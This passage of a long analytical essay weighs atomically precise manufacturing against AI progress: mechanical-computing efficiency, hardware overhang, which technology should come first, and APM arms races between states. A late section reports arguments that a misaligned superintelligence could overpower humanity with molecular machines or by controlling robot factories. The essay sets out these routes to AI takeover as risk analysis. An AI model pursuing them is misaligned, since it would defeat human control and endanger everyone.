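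Later work has tried to reduce the friction. In *Mechanical Computing Systems Using Only Links and Rotary Joints*, Merkle, Freitas and colleagues (2018) replaced the sliding rods with stiff bars and hinges. Their basic part is a lock with two inputs, connected so that once one has moved, the other cannot. They show that locks and see-saw levers can make every standard logic gate, a Fredkin gate and memory. For a molecular version with single bonds as hinges, they calculate a friction loss of about 2.4 × 10⁻²⁷ joules per hinge at 100 million cycles a second, around a millionth of Landauer's limit. This figure excludes the clock that drives the machine, which would have to store and return nearly all the energy it supplies.

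The hinged design is also much bulkier than rod logic. Merkle and colleagues modelled part of one molecular gate, and that part alone fills about 6,000 cubic nanometres, whereas Freitas allows 16 for a whole rod-logic gate. He estimates that a mechanical computer about as complex as Intel's first microprocessor, from 1971, would fit in a cube 33 nanometres across. The fragment of the hinged gate would take up a sixth of that cube. It contains 120,695 atoms, while the largest carbon pattern from the Ottawa laboratory has 18.

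Some evidence suggests that reversible molecular logic could work despite thermal motion. *Simulation of reversible molecular mechanical logic gates and circuits* (2022) modelled NAND gates without every atomic detail. A small simulated adding circuit made few errors and came close to the thermodynamic limits of efficiency. But connecting gates directly was unsuitable where a low error rate matters, and a processor needs very long chains of gates.

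### Against a current AI chip

NVIDIA's preliminary specification for its Rubin chip lists 35 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 4-bit numbers during training. The company also advertises 50 × 10¹⁵ for running finished models, but that figure assumes the chip can skip many zeros in the data. Each chip draws roughly 1.8 kilowatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth*, which gives about 2 × 10¹³ operations per joule at the training figure. The previous chip, Blackwell Ultra, performed about half as many per joule, based on figures in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets*.

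| Event | Energy in joules | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One 4-bit operation on Rubin | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | Published specification and reported power |
| One instruction on Drexler's computer | 10⁻¹⁶ | Calculation |
| Erasing one bit at room temperature | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ | Theory, supported by experiment |
| One rod-logic gate, upper limit | 10⁻²¹ | Calculation |
| One rod-logic gate, expected loss | 1.3 × 10⁻²³ | Calculation |
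| One molecular hinge, friction only | 2.4 × 10⁻²⁷ | Calculation |

Drexler's figure is 500 times Rubin's, but it is in instructions rather than operations, and an instruction is usually more work. An instruction makes a general-purpose processor do a job such as adding two numbers or fetching a value from memory, and the processor has to read and decode it each time. An operation on an AI chip is a single multiplication or addition, in Rubin's case on very short numbers, and the chip performs thousands of them under one command.

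The advantage could therefore be much larger than 500-fold. Suppose a nanofactory built a computer with Drexler's gates arranged like those in an AI chip, and each 4-bit operation took 1,000 gate operations, which is a rough guess. At 10⁻²¹ joules per gate operation, the computer would perform 10¹⁸ 4-bit operations per joule, or 50,000 times Rubin's figure.

The energy saving could also be much smaller, because AI systems use a great deal of energy moving data to and from memory. Rubin's power has to serve 288 gigabytes of memory, while Drexler's benchmark processor has little more than a kilobyte. At Freitas's density for mechanical memory, 288 gigabytes would fit into a cube about 60 micrometres across, roughly the width of a hair, but Drexler's headline figure does not include the energy needed to read that much memory at Rubin's speed.

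Jones's worry that sliding parts would lose far more energy than Drexler calculated also applies here. If the gates lost a thousand times as much, the computer would manage about 8 × 10¹³ instructions per joule, only four times the number of operations Rubin performs per joule. Running the computer more slowly would recover some of the lost efficiency. The plausible advantage therefore ranges from almost nothing to a factor of tens of thousands, and nobody can narrow that range much without building a gate.

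### From efficient to cheap

Better energy efficiency alone would not make AI much cheaper today. At eight cents per kilowatt-hour, a Rubin chip running all year uses about $1,260 of electricity, whereas leading AI chips sell for tens of thousands of dollars. A nanofactory would first help by making the hardware cheaper. Power and cooling would then become the main costs, and energy efficiency would matter more.

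Cooling would limit how tightly the processors could be packed. A cubic centimetre of Drexler's processors would give off about a megawatt of heat, and the cooling system he designed could remove only a tenth of that. His compact parallel computer would perform 10²¹ instructions per second. At the efficiency of his processors, that would take 100 kilowatts, about as much as 55 Rubin chips use.

Computing needs so little material that APM could transform it even if the products were too expensive for uses such as cars or solar panels. One of Drexler's processors weighs about 10⁻¹⁶ kilograms, so a milligram would hold ten billion of them and use 600 watts. At a million dollars per kilogram, a thousand times the limit for consequential APM, that milligram would cost one dollar.

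The process would have to be fast, though, because each processor contains about five billion atoms. A machine placing one atom a minute, the rate at which the Oak Ridge microscope places molecules, would need nearly ten thousand years to build one processor. At Drexler's pace of a million operations a second, it would take about 80 minutes.

### Less time to correct mistakes

People who worry about advanced AI have long worried about cheap hardware too. Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg made the argument in 2010, and Nick Bostrom developed it in *Superintelligence* (2014). If a shortage of computing power holds AI back, the first human-level system will need the largest machines available, and its owners will be able to run only a few copies until they get more hardware.

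If advanced AI is held back by software, hardware keeps getting cheaper while researchers work on the software, and once they succeed they can run a great many copies of the system at once. Bostrom calls the spare computing capacity a hardware overhang. Suppose a system able to do one researcher's work needs $10 million of computing a year. A company with $1 billion could run 100 copies for a year. If computing were 500 times cheaper, it could run 50,000 and set them all to improving AI.

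Umbrello and Baum connect APM to takeoff speed, meaning how quickly an AI goes from below human ability to far above it. People can train an AI to behave well while it is still improving, so a faster takeoff would leave them less time. The faster computers that APM might make possible would shorten that time. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher they quote, thought a very fast takeoff unlikely but expected it to become more likely as supporting technologies such as nanotechnology advanced.

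On these grounds Umbrello and Baum judged the net effect of APM on AI to be negative, and perhaps as important as its effects on climate change and nuclear war. They said this judgment depends on the risk of an AI catastrophe being large and on takeoff speed making a real difference to that risk. They did not quantify either condition, and left out any benefits of having AI sooner.

They did count one opposing effect, which was that the small, cheap sensors APM could make might help governments find groups developing AI without proper precautions. They gave this limited weight because such monitoring could do more harm than good, through its effects on privacy and on relations between states. Another reason to discount it is that APM would also shrink computers, making them harder to find.

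### What happened without it

When Umbrello and Baum wrote in 2018, AI matched or beat people only in narrow fields such as chess. Since then, general-purpose AI has advanced very quickly on conventional chips. Davidson and Hadshar wrote in 2025 that AI algorithms were doubling in efficiency at least once a year, and that the computing power per dollar of AI chips was doubling about every two years. At those rates, after a decade algorithms would be about 1,000 times as efficient and a dollar would buy about 32 times as much computing power.

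APM turned out not to be necessary for rapid progress in AI. AI became capable while developers were short of chips, so the scenario in which very cheap nanotechnological computers are already available when capable AI arrives did not happen. The remaining risk is a sudden, large increase in hardware for AI systems that are already capable. At Davidson and Hadshar's rates, a 500-fold fall in the cost of computing would equal about nine years of progress in algorithms or eighteen years of progress in chips. Whether such a jump would still matter depends on how far AI had advanced by then, and in their account nanotechnology comes last.

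### What APM could still add

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which they call a rough research note, estimates how much further software, chips and chip production could each go. They start from about 10¹³ operations per joule for current chips, close to the Rubin figure. They think conventional technology could improve on that about 200-fold.

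They then calculate a ceiling from Landauer's limit. A joule is enough for at most about 3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures. An operation on two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and outputs 8, so it erases at least 8, which they round up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. This gives a ceiling of 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, about three million times today's figure, though reversible computing could exceed it.

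On these numbers, the best conventional chips would still fall short of the Landauer ceiling by a factor of about 15,000. APM could close part of that gap, though another way of making chips might do so first. How far conventional chips can improve is also uncertain. In *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu found that CMOS, the technology of nearly all current chips, could become 50 to 1,000 times more energy efficient. A 1,000-fold improvement on 10¹³ operations per joule would give 10¹⁶, which equals Drexler's headline number, although these operations are smaller than his instructions.

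APM would probably not make the smallest features much smaller, either. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* argues that transistors will stop shrinking by the time their key dimensions reach 0.7 nanometres. Drexler's rods are about 1 nanometre wide. The gain in density would have to come from stacking logic in three dimensions, which makes the cooling problem worse.

APM may have more room to speed up AI by increasing chip production than by improving chip design. Davidson and colleagues think the number of chips in use on Earth could grow about 300,000-fold, assuming that AI's share of electricity rises 100-fold and solar power raises the world's energy supply about 3,000-fold. Both increases would require enormous amounts of manufacturing, and cheap solar film is one of the products Drexler expects from APM.

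The largest item on their list is better software, which needs no new hardware. They estimate that it could make computing about 10¹³ times as effective for AI, the midpoint of a range from 10⁹ to 10¹⁷. The estimate rests partly on a guess, made before GPT-6 existed, about how much computing its training would take. Even the bottom of the range is hundreds of times the total improvement they think chips can make before reaching the Landauer limit. If they are roughly right, AI could advance a very long way before it needed anything from a nanofactory.

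### If chips could be made anywhere

Governments have tried to control AI partly by controlling chips. In 2022 the United States began restricting sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. Such controls are possible because very few firms can make the chips, new plants cost billions of dollars, and large computing centres use too much power to hide easily. Umbrello and Baum wrote before those restrictions, and Davidson and colleagues discuss physical limits rather than policy, so the effect of APM on chip controls has to be inferred.

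A nanofactory that could make AI chips and copies of itself would remove the reason chips are scarce. A country with one nanofactory, common raw materials and the design files would no longer need a foreign supplier. Export controls would have to cover nanofactories and designs instead, and anyone with a design file can copy it for free.

The computers would also be easier to hide. If they were 500 times as efficient as today's, a computing centre that now needs 100 megawatts would need 200 kilowatts, about as much as a large supermarket. Inspectors could no longer rely on power lines and cooling towers to find it.

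Fewer people than now might control the best hardware at first, though control could loosen later. The first state or company with a nanofactory would have better chips than anyone else and could refuse to share them. Early nanofactories might also handle only carbon and a few other elements. If so, they could not copy a Rubin chip, which contains silicon and several metals, and their owners would need new chip designs and software. This work would give governments some time to change the rules.

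Chip controls are becoming less effective even without APM. If algorithms double in efficiency every year, a system that takes 100,000 chips to train today will take about 100 in ten years, and a limit that applies only to the largest projects will not cover it. A nanofactory could weaken the controls as much within months of making its first useful chip.

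## Could AI bring it about sooner, and which would be safer to have first?

AI will probably speed up the development of atomically precise manufacturing, if the technology is possible at all. How much it helps depends on how much slow laboratory work good design can replace. AI can already design proteins and steer microscopes, but computers cannot yet reliably predict which of two similar bonds will break.

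Writers on AI have asked for about twenty years whether it would be safer for AI or APM to come first, and most of those who took a side preferred AI. AI now looks nearly certain to come first, but these writers wanted an AI that people could trust to manage what came next, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that.

### What AI can speed up

In a talk on his company's website, Self-Aware Systems (2007), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro predicted that whichever came first, advanced AI or atomically precise manufacturing, would lead to the other within a few years. AI could solve the last problems in building molecular machines that copy themselves, and such machines could make computers powerful enough to model a human brain directly.

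The first half of that prediction depends on the hurdles being mostly intellectual. Some are, since a factory needs tool molecules, moving parts and ten stages of machinery that fit together, and AI can search through far more designs than people can. An AI could suggest hundreds of changes a day to a tool molecule like the Ottawa team's, but someone would still have to make each molecule and try it.

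Simulation could rule out many of the bad ideas. Neural networks trained on detailed quantum calculations can estimate the forces between atoms with a small fraction of the computation, so they can simulate a moving part for much longer than the quantum calculations can. But they also reproduce the errors in the calculations they were trained on. A network trained on results from the Ottawa team's method, for example, would have been faster but no better at predicting which bond would break.

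One reason AI has advanced so quickly in mathematics is that a program can check a proof, whereas chemists have no program that can verify a molecular tool in this way. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in his newsletter that an AI system had a complete proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing, by the third day of its run. A proof-checking program then verified every step.

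AI could also run the experiments. A thousand automated microscopes, each making one attempt a minute, the pace at Oak Ridge, would make 1.44 million attempts a day. About two days without a failure would be good evidence that a step fails less than once in a million attempts. Drexler's designs call for about one failure in a trillion, which the same microscopes would need about 5,700 years to confirm. Developers would have to trust calculations, correct errors as they went, or build much faster machines first.

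In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimate that research effort would have to grow about 1,000-fold to produce a century of technological progress in ten years. They raise this to 10,000-fold because physical experiments and equipment would slow progress. Even in their conservative scenario, research effort grows ten million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers. They expect simulations to replace many experiments in fields such as biochemistry and materials science, and AI to plan the remaining ones extremely carefully.

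The factor of ten is an assumption, though the margin above it is large. The bigger problem for APM is that the argument is about technology as a whole. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that mathematics and computing could supply a century's worth of progress even if some experimental fields barely moved. They expect less acceleration where experiments are slow or expensive, and mechanosynthesis experiments are currently slow and expensive.

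### The industrial explosion

More laboratories and equipment would ease that constraint, and AI might eventually build them. Davidson and Hadshar describe how this could lead to an industrial explosion, in which physical production grows faster and faster because machines make more machines without human labour. They expect it to start after AI has begun to speed up its own development, because mental tasks are easier to automate than physical ones. Developers can also copy a trained AI millions of times at once, whereas manufacturing millions of robots takes years.

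In the first stage, AI directs human workers. People might wear cameras and microphones so an AI could advise them while they work. Davidson and Hadshar guess that better-performing workers would double output, better-run firms would triple it, and office workers moving into manual jobs would double it again, raising output about tenfold in total. This stage could come early because it needs no new machinery.

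Human physical labor then becomes the limit, and robots take over that work. As in a nanofactory, the whole network of factories could copy itself, even though no single machine would.

Nanotechnology comes last because the robot factories eventually reach a limit too. Small things can generally be built faster than large ones, just as bacteria reproduce faster than animals, so making the machinery smaller has a lasting advantage. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast conversation between Davidson and MacAskill, calls this final stage atomically precise manufacturing.

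Davidson and Hadshar allow that AI could develop advanced nanotechnology without an industrial explosion first, in which case growth could be faster from the start. Their main sequence, in which the explosion comes before nanotechnology, is most plausible if APM needs a lot of equipment and experiment. If design is the main obstacle, APM could arrive while people still do most of the world's physical work.

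### From a year to a few days

The world's stock of robots most recently doubled in six years. Davidson and Hadshar think that with today's machines and plentiful AI to run them, the first doublings might take about a year each.

They reach that figure in two ways. After subtracting the cost of inputs, American manufacturers produce goods each year worth about half the value of their plant and equipment. If all of that output were new plant and equipment, the stock would double in about two years, and AI management might at least halve the time. They also consider a humanoid robot that costs $100,000. Working day and night at twice the average worker's productivity, it would do $240,000 of work a year and pay for itself in five months. Building new factories would lengthen this to between one and two years, and savings on human mental labour might bring it back to about one. An appendix to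 the same research note gives "a few years", so even the starting point is uncertain.

Growth would then accelerate as robots became cheaper to make. Davidson and Hadshar infer from past cost reductions in other industries that the number of robots would double one to five times before the growth rate itself doubled. If the first doubling took a year and the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, a middle value, the doubling time would fall below a week after 18 doublings, or about six years, when there would be 260,000 times as many robots. If the growth rate doubled after every five doublings instead, this would take about ten years, and the number of robots would grow a billion-fold.

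There might be enough energy for that many. By their estimate, 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could run 10¹⁴ humanoid robots, a billion times the number people have built so far and about 12,000 for every person alive. They warn that some other part of the system, such as factories or infrastructure, might improve more slowly and hold back the rest.

Cost curves give implausible results if extrapolated far enough. In the most aggressive version, the robots double in less than a second. Davidson and Hadshar therefore look to biology for a limit. Some bacteria double within hours but are probably too simple to build complicated machinery. Fruit flies have brains and can act on what they sense. They become adults in about seven days, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day, so one pair could become about 200 adults in eight days, a doubling time of a little over a day. Rats, a more cautious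 comparison, take about six weeks to double. Davidson and Hadshar conclude from these cases that a machine economy might eventually double in days or weeks.

The flies do show that complicated, mobile objects can multiply that fast. But a fly makes only more flies, from food that other organisms have already assembled. A self-sufficient machine economy would have to mine, refine and transport its materials, and make many thousands of different products. Molecular machinery builds flies, so they are better evidence for fast growth in something like living cells than in steel robots. Their doubling time is close to the three days Snodin requires of consequential APM, but much longer than the one hour in Drexler's design, which no animal comes near.

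### How likely is it by 2040?

In 2022 Snodin made one of the few numerical forecasts that link the two technologies. It covered "advanced nanotechnology", which includes APM and any other nanoscale technology that could manufacture about as well as consequential APM. He gave a 16% chance that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, would arrive by 2040. He gave a 50% chance that advanced nanotechnology is feasible. If the AI arrived by then and the nanotechnology was feasible, he gave a 40% chance that someone would develop the nanotechnology between the AI's arrival and 2040.

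Multiplying the three gives 3.2%. Snodin added 1 to 2% for futures in which the nanotechnology arrives without transformative AI coming first, for a total of 4 to 5%. He described the numbers as made up and unstable.

Many people now expect transformative AI much sooner than Snodin did in 2022. Raising the first factor to 80% and leaving the others unchanged gives 16%. But if AI comes sooner, it will also have more time to do the work before 2040, so the third factor should rise too.

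A simple model illustrates how much the arrival date of transformative AI matters. Suppose nanotechnology is feasible and the AI, once it exists, has a 10% chance each year of completing it. If the AI arrives in 2035, it has five years, and the chance of success by 2040 is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, which is close to Snodin's figure. If it arrives in 2030, the chance is 65%. The extra five years might matter even more in reality, because a long engineering project is unlikely to finish in its first few years.

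| Case | Transformative AI by 2040 | Feasible | Developed in time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snodin's guesses in 2022 | 16% | 50% | 40% | 3% |
| AI more likely | 80% | 50% | 40% | 16% |
| AI more likely and earlier | 80% | 50% | 65% | 26% |
| The same, for consequential APM only | 80% | 15% | 65% | 8% |

The last row uses the middle of Snodin's 5 to 25% range for the chance that consequential APM is feasible. In the last three rows, his extra 1 to 2% should shrink to a fraction of a percent, because few futures remain in which AI does not come first.

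The 80% and the 10% a year are inputs chosen to illustrate how the estimate behaves. But the table does show that the answer now depends much less on whether AI arrives than on whether the nanotechnology is feasible and how much AI can speed up the laboratory work.

Another of Snodin's guesses suggests that 65% may be too high. He thought researchers had come perhaps 10% of the way to APM in 35 years, and at that pace the rest would take 315 years. If AI produced a century of progress per decade, the rest would take about 32 years, so AI that arrived in 2030 would lead to APM in the early 2060s. Reaching APM by 2040 would require progress about thirty times as fast as before. Few people have worked on APM, so more money and staff would provide part of that increase, which makes it more plausible.

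### Which should come first?

Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that it would be better for superintelligence to arrive before advanced nanotechnology because, if its arrival went well, it could protect people from the dangers of nanotechnology. In the reverse order, people would have to survive nanotechnology without that help and then still face the risks of superintelligence.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that superintelligence carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and that APM developed without its help carries 5%. With APM first, the combined risk is 14.5%. With superintelligence first, it is 10%, as long as the superintelligence completely removes the danger from APM. But if the extra years before superintelligence allowed researchers to cut its risk to 4%, putting APM first would give a combined risk of about 9% and become the safer order. Bostrom's argument therefore works only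 if superintelligence is about as dangerous whenever it arrives, a weakness he recognised.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), an early writer on the dangers of AI, had already suggested in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* that the choice should depend less on which technology is more dangerous than on whether solving one would help with the other. He thought a safe AI would help people cope with nanotechnology, whereas nanotechnology would provide enormous computing power, making AI easier to build but not easier to build safely. On that view, developing APM first is a poor way to gain time for AI safety, because it would also speed up AI.

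Goertzel also wanted AI first but was much less afraid of it. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) doubted that anyone could guarantee a friendly AI and looked for ways to improve the odds. One was to develop advanced AI early, before the supporting technology became so powerful that people with little interest in ethics could rush ahead by brute force. Another was to keep the early stages of the AI's self-improvement slow, with people closely involved.

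Reviewing Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Goertzel (2015) accused him of exaggerating the danger from AI and neglecting other dangers. As technology improves, fewer people with less knowledge can do more damage, and Goertzel saw no reason to assume that defences would keep up. He proposed an "AI nanny" that would police dangerous technologies while more advanced AI developed gradually. He conceded that this would be a sort of police state, but thought that a compassionate AI and an end to scarcity would make it unlike any before it.

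Foresight Institute's *nanotech and ai* makes a similar case with an analogy. Children lost in a forest full of wolves might be better off with guns, although it would be a close call. Having a well-built AI would be like having an adult with them. The case for AI first therefore depends heavily on the AI being well built, because a badly built superintelligence would be another danger, and probably the worst one.

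Umbrello and Baum object that Bostrom assumes APM would do more harm than good without an AI to guide it. They found no basis for this assumption, since APM might do a great deal to limit climate change and make nuclear disarmament easier. Waiting for superintelligence would delay those benefits.

Waiting does have a downside, but the objection does not defeat the argument. APM could be beneficial on balance and still carry a small risk of catastrophe that a safe superintelligence would remove. Bostrom's argument holds only if that reduction in risk is worth more than the benefits lost by waiting. Those losses would be fairly small if the wait were only a few years, as Omohundro expected, but over fifty years they could include much of the climate damage that APM would have prevented.

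### What remains of the choice

AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed for years to prove, while mechanosynthesis has produced only a few tiny patterns. Nobody could realistically arrange for a working nanofactory to arrive before powerful AI.

AI has been developed in some of the largest and most conspicuous computing centres ever built, while the leading work on mechanosynthesis went on for years largely out of sight. Goertzel had expected the reverse. He agreed with Bostrom that hackers in a living room might build advanced AI with little warning, while a molecular assembler would need new hardware that outsiders would notice.

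People can still influence whether APM arrives before or after an AI they have good reason to trust. Bostrom and Yudkowsky wanted a safe superintelligence in place to manage nanotechnology. There could instead be a period when AI is able to help build a nanofactory but not reliable enough to guard against its misuse. If that period is long, APM could arrive during it, bringing much of the danger that developing AI first was supposed to avoid.

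MacAskill and Moorhouse take this possibility seriously. They list atomically precise manufacturing among "highly destructive technologies", alongside new biological weapons, drone swarms and vastly larger nuclear arsenals. They include it because they think equipment able to make chips and medicines could also produce the other weapons and some entirely new ones. They also think a burst of AI-driven technology would raise the yearly risk of global catastrophe for many years, and that some of these challenges would arrive before people had a superintelligence they could safely rely on.

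They also imagine the past century running ten times as fast. Around 200 days would then separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first atomic bomb test, and in that time governments would have to learn the physics, agree that it mattered and decide what to do. APM would probably give more warning than fission did, because so many steps remain, but the same acceleration would shorten each step.

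People may also understand less of what is happening. Clark believes science and technology are beginning to advance faster than people can make sense of the results. People can tolerate not understanding a proof because a program can check it, but those approving a design for a self-copying factory would need to know what else it could make.

### Would a hostile AI need it?

Some writers worry most that an AI would use molecular machines for its own purposes. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would have goals its makers did not intend and could overpower humanity. They discuss molecular machinery as one way it could do so. Living cells show that tiny machines can multiply using common materials, and Yudkowsky and Soares see no reason to think evolution found the best possible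 designs. They do not claim to know which method an AI would choose, but a beginner can be confident of losing to a chess grandmaster without being able to predict the moves.

The pseudonymous blogger titotal, who has a background in computational physics, examined an earlier version of the idea in 2023. Yudkowsky had often used "diamondoid bacteria" as an example of what an AI might build. According to titotal, scientists did not use the term. Research on building diamond structures mechanically consisted mostly of calculations by a small group, with very few experiments. In titotal's view, an AI would need a long programme of laboratory work to succeed, so it would be very unlikely to do so quickly and in secret.

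In *For FAI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a writer who designed new materials for a living accepted that molecular machines might be possible but doubted that a lack of cleverness was all that stood in the way.

The experiments since 2023 have weakened one part of titotal's case, because researchers have now placed carbon mechanically on silicon. The experiments support the rest of the case, because progress took years of work with specialised equipment and trials contradicted some of the predictions. An AI trying to take this route in secret would need the same instruments and slow tests, as well as people or robots to do the physical work.

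That is a good reply to the claim that molecular machines would give an AI a sudden and unstoppable means of attack, but a much weaker one to the broader fear of an AI takeover. An AI that already controlled factories, laboratories or weapons might not need APM. Davidson and Hadshar note that many routes to a takeover involve AI controlling new physical infrastructure, so a faster industrial explosion could make the danger arrive sooner. On their timetable, an AI could be running most of the world's robot factories well before anyone had built a nanofactory.

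## Would it set off an arms race between states?

States would probably race to develop atomically precise manufacturing once it seemed only a few years away, because none would want a rival to be the only one with it. Whether the race would end in war is much less certain. Nobody has built weapons with this technology, so writers on both sides rely on calculations of how fast production could grow and on comparisons with older arms races.

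Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland set out much of the case for alarm in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a conference paper that some later writers date to 2003. He thought that nuclear weapons had produced a stalemate, because neither superpower could expect to win a war, and that APM would break it. Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder took the argument further in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). They guessed that a global war fought with APM weapons, or world domination by governments that had them, was highly likely before 2100. They also thought APM might arrive before 2020 if a large programme started around 2010, but none did.

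### From one kilogram to a million tonnes

Drexler warned in *Engines of Creation* that a state with self-copying machinery could produce advanced weapons quickly and in huge numbers. A state that wants a much larger arsenal today has to expand its factories first, which takes years, but nanofactories could expand themselves.

A state with one kilogram of APM equipment would have to double it about 30 times to reach a million tonnes, or a billion kilograms, since 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion. Gubrud suggested that simple replicators might copy themselves in fifteen minutes. Drexler has used 10,000 seconds, a little under three hours, for a production system. Snodin's threshold for consequential APM is three days.

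These doubling times leave out energy. Phoenix and Treder cite a calculation that a primitive nanofactory would use about 200 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of product. At that rate, the last doubling, which produces half of the million tonnes, would need about 100 billion kilowatt-hours.

| Doubling time | Source | Time for 30 doublings | Average power during the last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | Gubrud | 7.5 hours | 400 terawatts |
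| 10,000 seconds | Drexler | 3.5 days | 36 terawatts |
| 3 days | Snodin | 90 days | 1.4 terawatts |

The world's power stations produce about 3.5 terawatts on average, and total human energy use averages about 20 terawatts. Gubrud's pace would require twenty times that total, and Drexler's nearly twice. Even Snodin's would take 40% of the world's electricity for three days.

Nanofactories could make their own solar film, but if each square metre weighed 50 grams and produced 40 watts, averaged over day and night, the film would take about ten days to collect the energy used to make it. A state that relied instead on 50 gigawatts from its existing grid, about a tenth of average American electricity production, could make 6,000 tonnes a day. At that rate, a million tonnes would take five and a half months, however fast the machines could copy themselves. More efficient machines would shorten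 these times in proportion.

Nearly all that energy would end up as heat. At Drexler's pace, removing it with water that warmed by 10°C would take about four times the flow of the Amazon. Raw material is a smaller problem, since the world produces a million tonnes of natural gas in about three hours. But the last doubling at Drexler's pace would need, in under three hours, at least half a million tonnes in one place, or about seven large tankers of liquefied gas.

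The result would still be factories rather than weapons. Making an equal weight of weapons would take at least one more doubling time, and people or AI systems would have to design, test and deploy them. Phoenix and Treder expected software to take most of the effort, because adding a motor to a design is much easier than controlling it in a real robot. AI that writes software would reduce that effort but help less with testing, since commanders would still not know how a new weapon would perform against a real enemy.

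On these figures, a surprise build-up would take months rather than days. That is still very fast by military standards, since a single large warship takes years to build.

### The cost of starting late

Exponential growth would put pressure on a state to start before its rivals. Gubrud estimated that a state one generation of replicators behind would have roughly half its rival's forces. At Drexler's growth rate, a state that started one day late would face a rival with about 400 times as much equipment. At Snodin's rate, the rival would have only 26% more after a day's delay, but five times as much after a week's and about a thousand times as much after a month's.

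Strategists call an arms race unstable if surging ahead brings a significant advantage. Gubrud thought APM virtually guaranteed this kind of instability between states with similar technology and resources. Neither could risk waiting to see what the other was doing, and a state with slightly worse machines would have the strongest reason to start early and in secret.

The energy calculation weakens his argument, because growth stops being exponential once all the available power is in use. With 50 gigawatts, a state working at Drexler's pace would reach that limit at about 700 tonnes, and its total would then grow by the same amount each day. If two states each had 50 gigawatts and one started a week earlier, it would be only about 4% ahead by the time it reached a million tonnes. Having more power stations, or adding them faster, would be a bigger advantage. A late start would hurt most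 in the first weeks, when one side might have a few hundred tonnes of advanced weapons and the other almost none.

### New designs and hidden factories

APM could also shorten the time between generations of weapons. According to Phoenix and Treder, a designer could have a prototype within hours, without retooling or ordering parts, and the prototype would cost no more to make than a copy of the finished product. Failed designs would waste little money, so designers could take bigger risks, and they could put a successful design into mass production the same day.

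A state that counted its rival's weapons could then learn little about the threat it would face a month later. Gubrud feared that secret, untested and even "virtual" (presumably designed but not yet built) arsenals, which a state could produce at short notice, would make every state less confident that it could resist or retaliate.

Gubrud took the early nuclear age as a warning. The Cuban missile crisis came thirteen years after the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, and in that time long-range missiles cut the warning of an attack from hours to minutes. The superpowers kept adding missiles for decades, but Gubrud thought the danger was greatest when the technology was new and changing quickly. His example also supports a more hopeful reading, because the two governments resolved the crisis.

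Concealment would make the uncertainty worse. A nuclear weapons programme is slow, expensive and fairly easy for other states to track, but Phoenix and Treder thought a smuggler could carry a "starter" nanofactory more easily than a stick of gum and use it to build larger nanofactories.

A state could hide the starter factory it needs to begin a large build-up, but probably not the build-up itself. A site using tens of gigawatts would need enormous power lines or solar fields and would give off heat that satellites could see. Rivals would therefore get some warning, though they might have only weeks to act on it.

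### Less trade and cheaper wars

States that trade heavily with each other have an incentive to keep the peace. Phoenix and Treder expected nanofactories to weaken this incentive, because a country that had them could meet almost all its material needs from local resources. Countries could still trade information, but it is so easy to copy that this trade might cause new quarrels over theft.

They also expected attackers to lose less in a war. Robots could occupy territory without risking the attacker's soldiers, and a country that could rebuild its cities quickly would have less to fear from their destruction. Gubrud added that countries that relied on raw material exports or cheap labour would lose their income and come to depend on the leading powers. Those powers might compete for places that had become worth exploiting, such as the deep sea, Antarctica and space. He thought disputes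 over these places were the most likely to divide even friendly democracies.

The claim that nanofactories would make war more likely by reducing trade is the weakest part of the case for alarm. Britain and Germany were major trading partners in 1914 and went to war anyway, so losing trade may remove less protection than this argument implies. A country that made its own fuel and materials would also have less reason to fight over another country's oil. And early nanofactories that worked only with carbon and a few other elements would leave much of today's trade in place.

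### The temptation to strike first

Strategists call a crisis unstable if the side that attacks first gains a significant advantage. Gubrud thought the oceans and space would be the most dangerous places, because rival forces would mix there with no border between them. As each side added weapons, the nearest enemy would be closer and an attack would take less time. One side could strike everywhere at once and do much of the damage before the other responded. Dense sensor networks would also find missile submarines, which states now rely on to retaliate after a surprise attack.

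War might also begin without anyone choosing it. Phoenix and Treder pointed out that autonomous weapons with very fast reactions, operating close together, could turn an accident into a battle. They doubted that deterrence would work as it had between the United States and the Soviet Union, because many states might have APM and the balance among them would keep shifting.

They also worried about a state that had APM alone. A lead of a few months might be decisive, so the leader would have a motive to disarm everyone else before losing it. If all governments reasoned this way, a state that developed APM without being attacked would conclude that it was first and should strike immediately.

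That reasoning assumes governments would be much more ruthless than the nearest precedent suggests. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union to keep its monopoly. But the United States had few bombs and could not be sure of winning, and a state with APM might expect its advantage to grow much faster.

Gubrud thought a decisive lead unlikely. Reaching APM a few years early would cost a great deal, so states that spent less would not be far behind. Existing nuclear arsenals would deter an attack until APM was very advanced, and he doubted that democratic leaders would start an unprovoked war against a large country. He expected several powers to reach APM at about the same time and feared the confrontation among them. He still thought states would race, because each would fear a rival's decisive lead even if no such lead was likely.

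### Could one country simply outgrow the rest?

A state might gain a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough for it to overpower all others, without attacking anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) explains how this could happen once AI and robots can do nearly all work.

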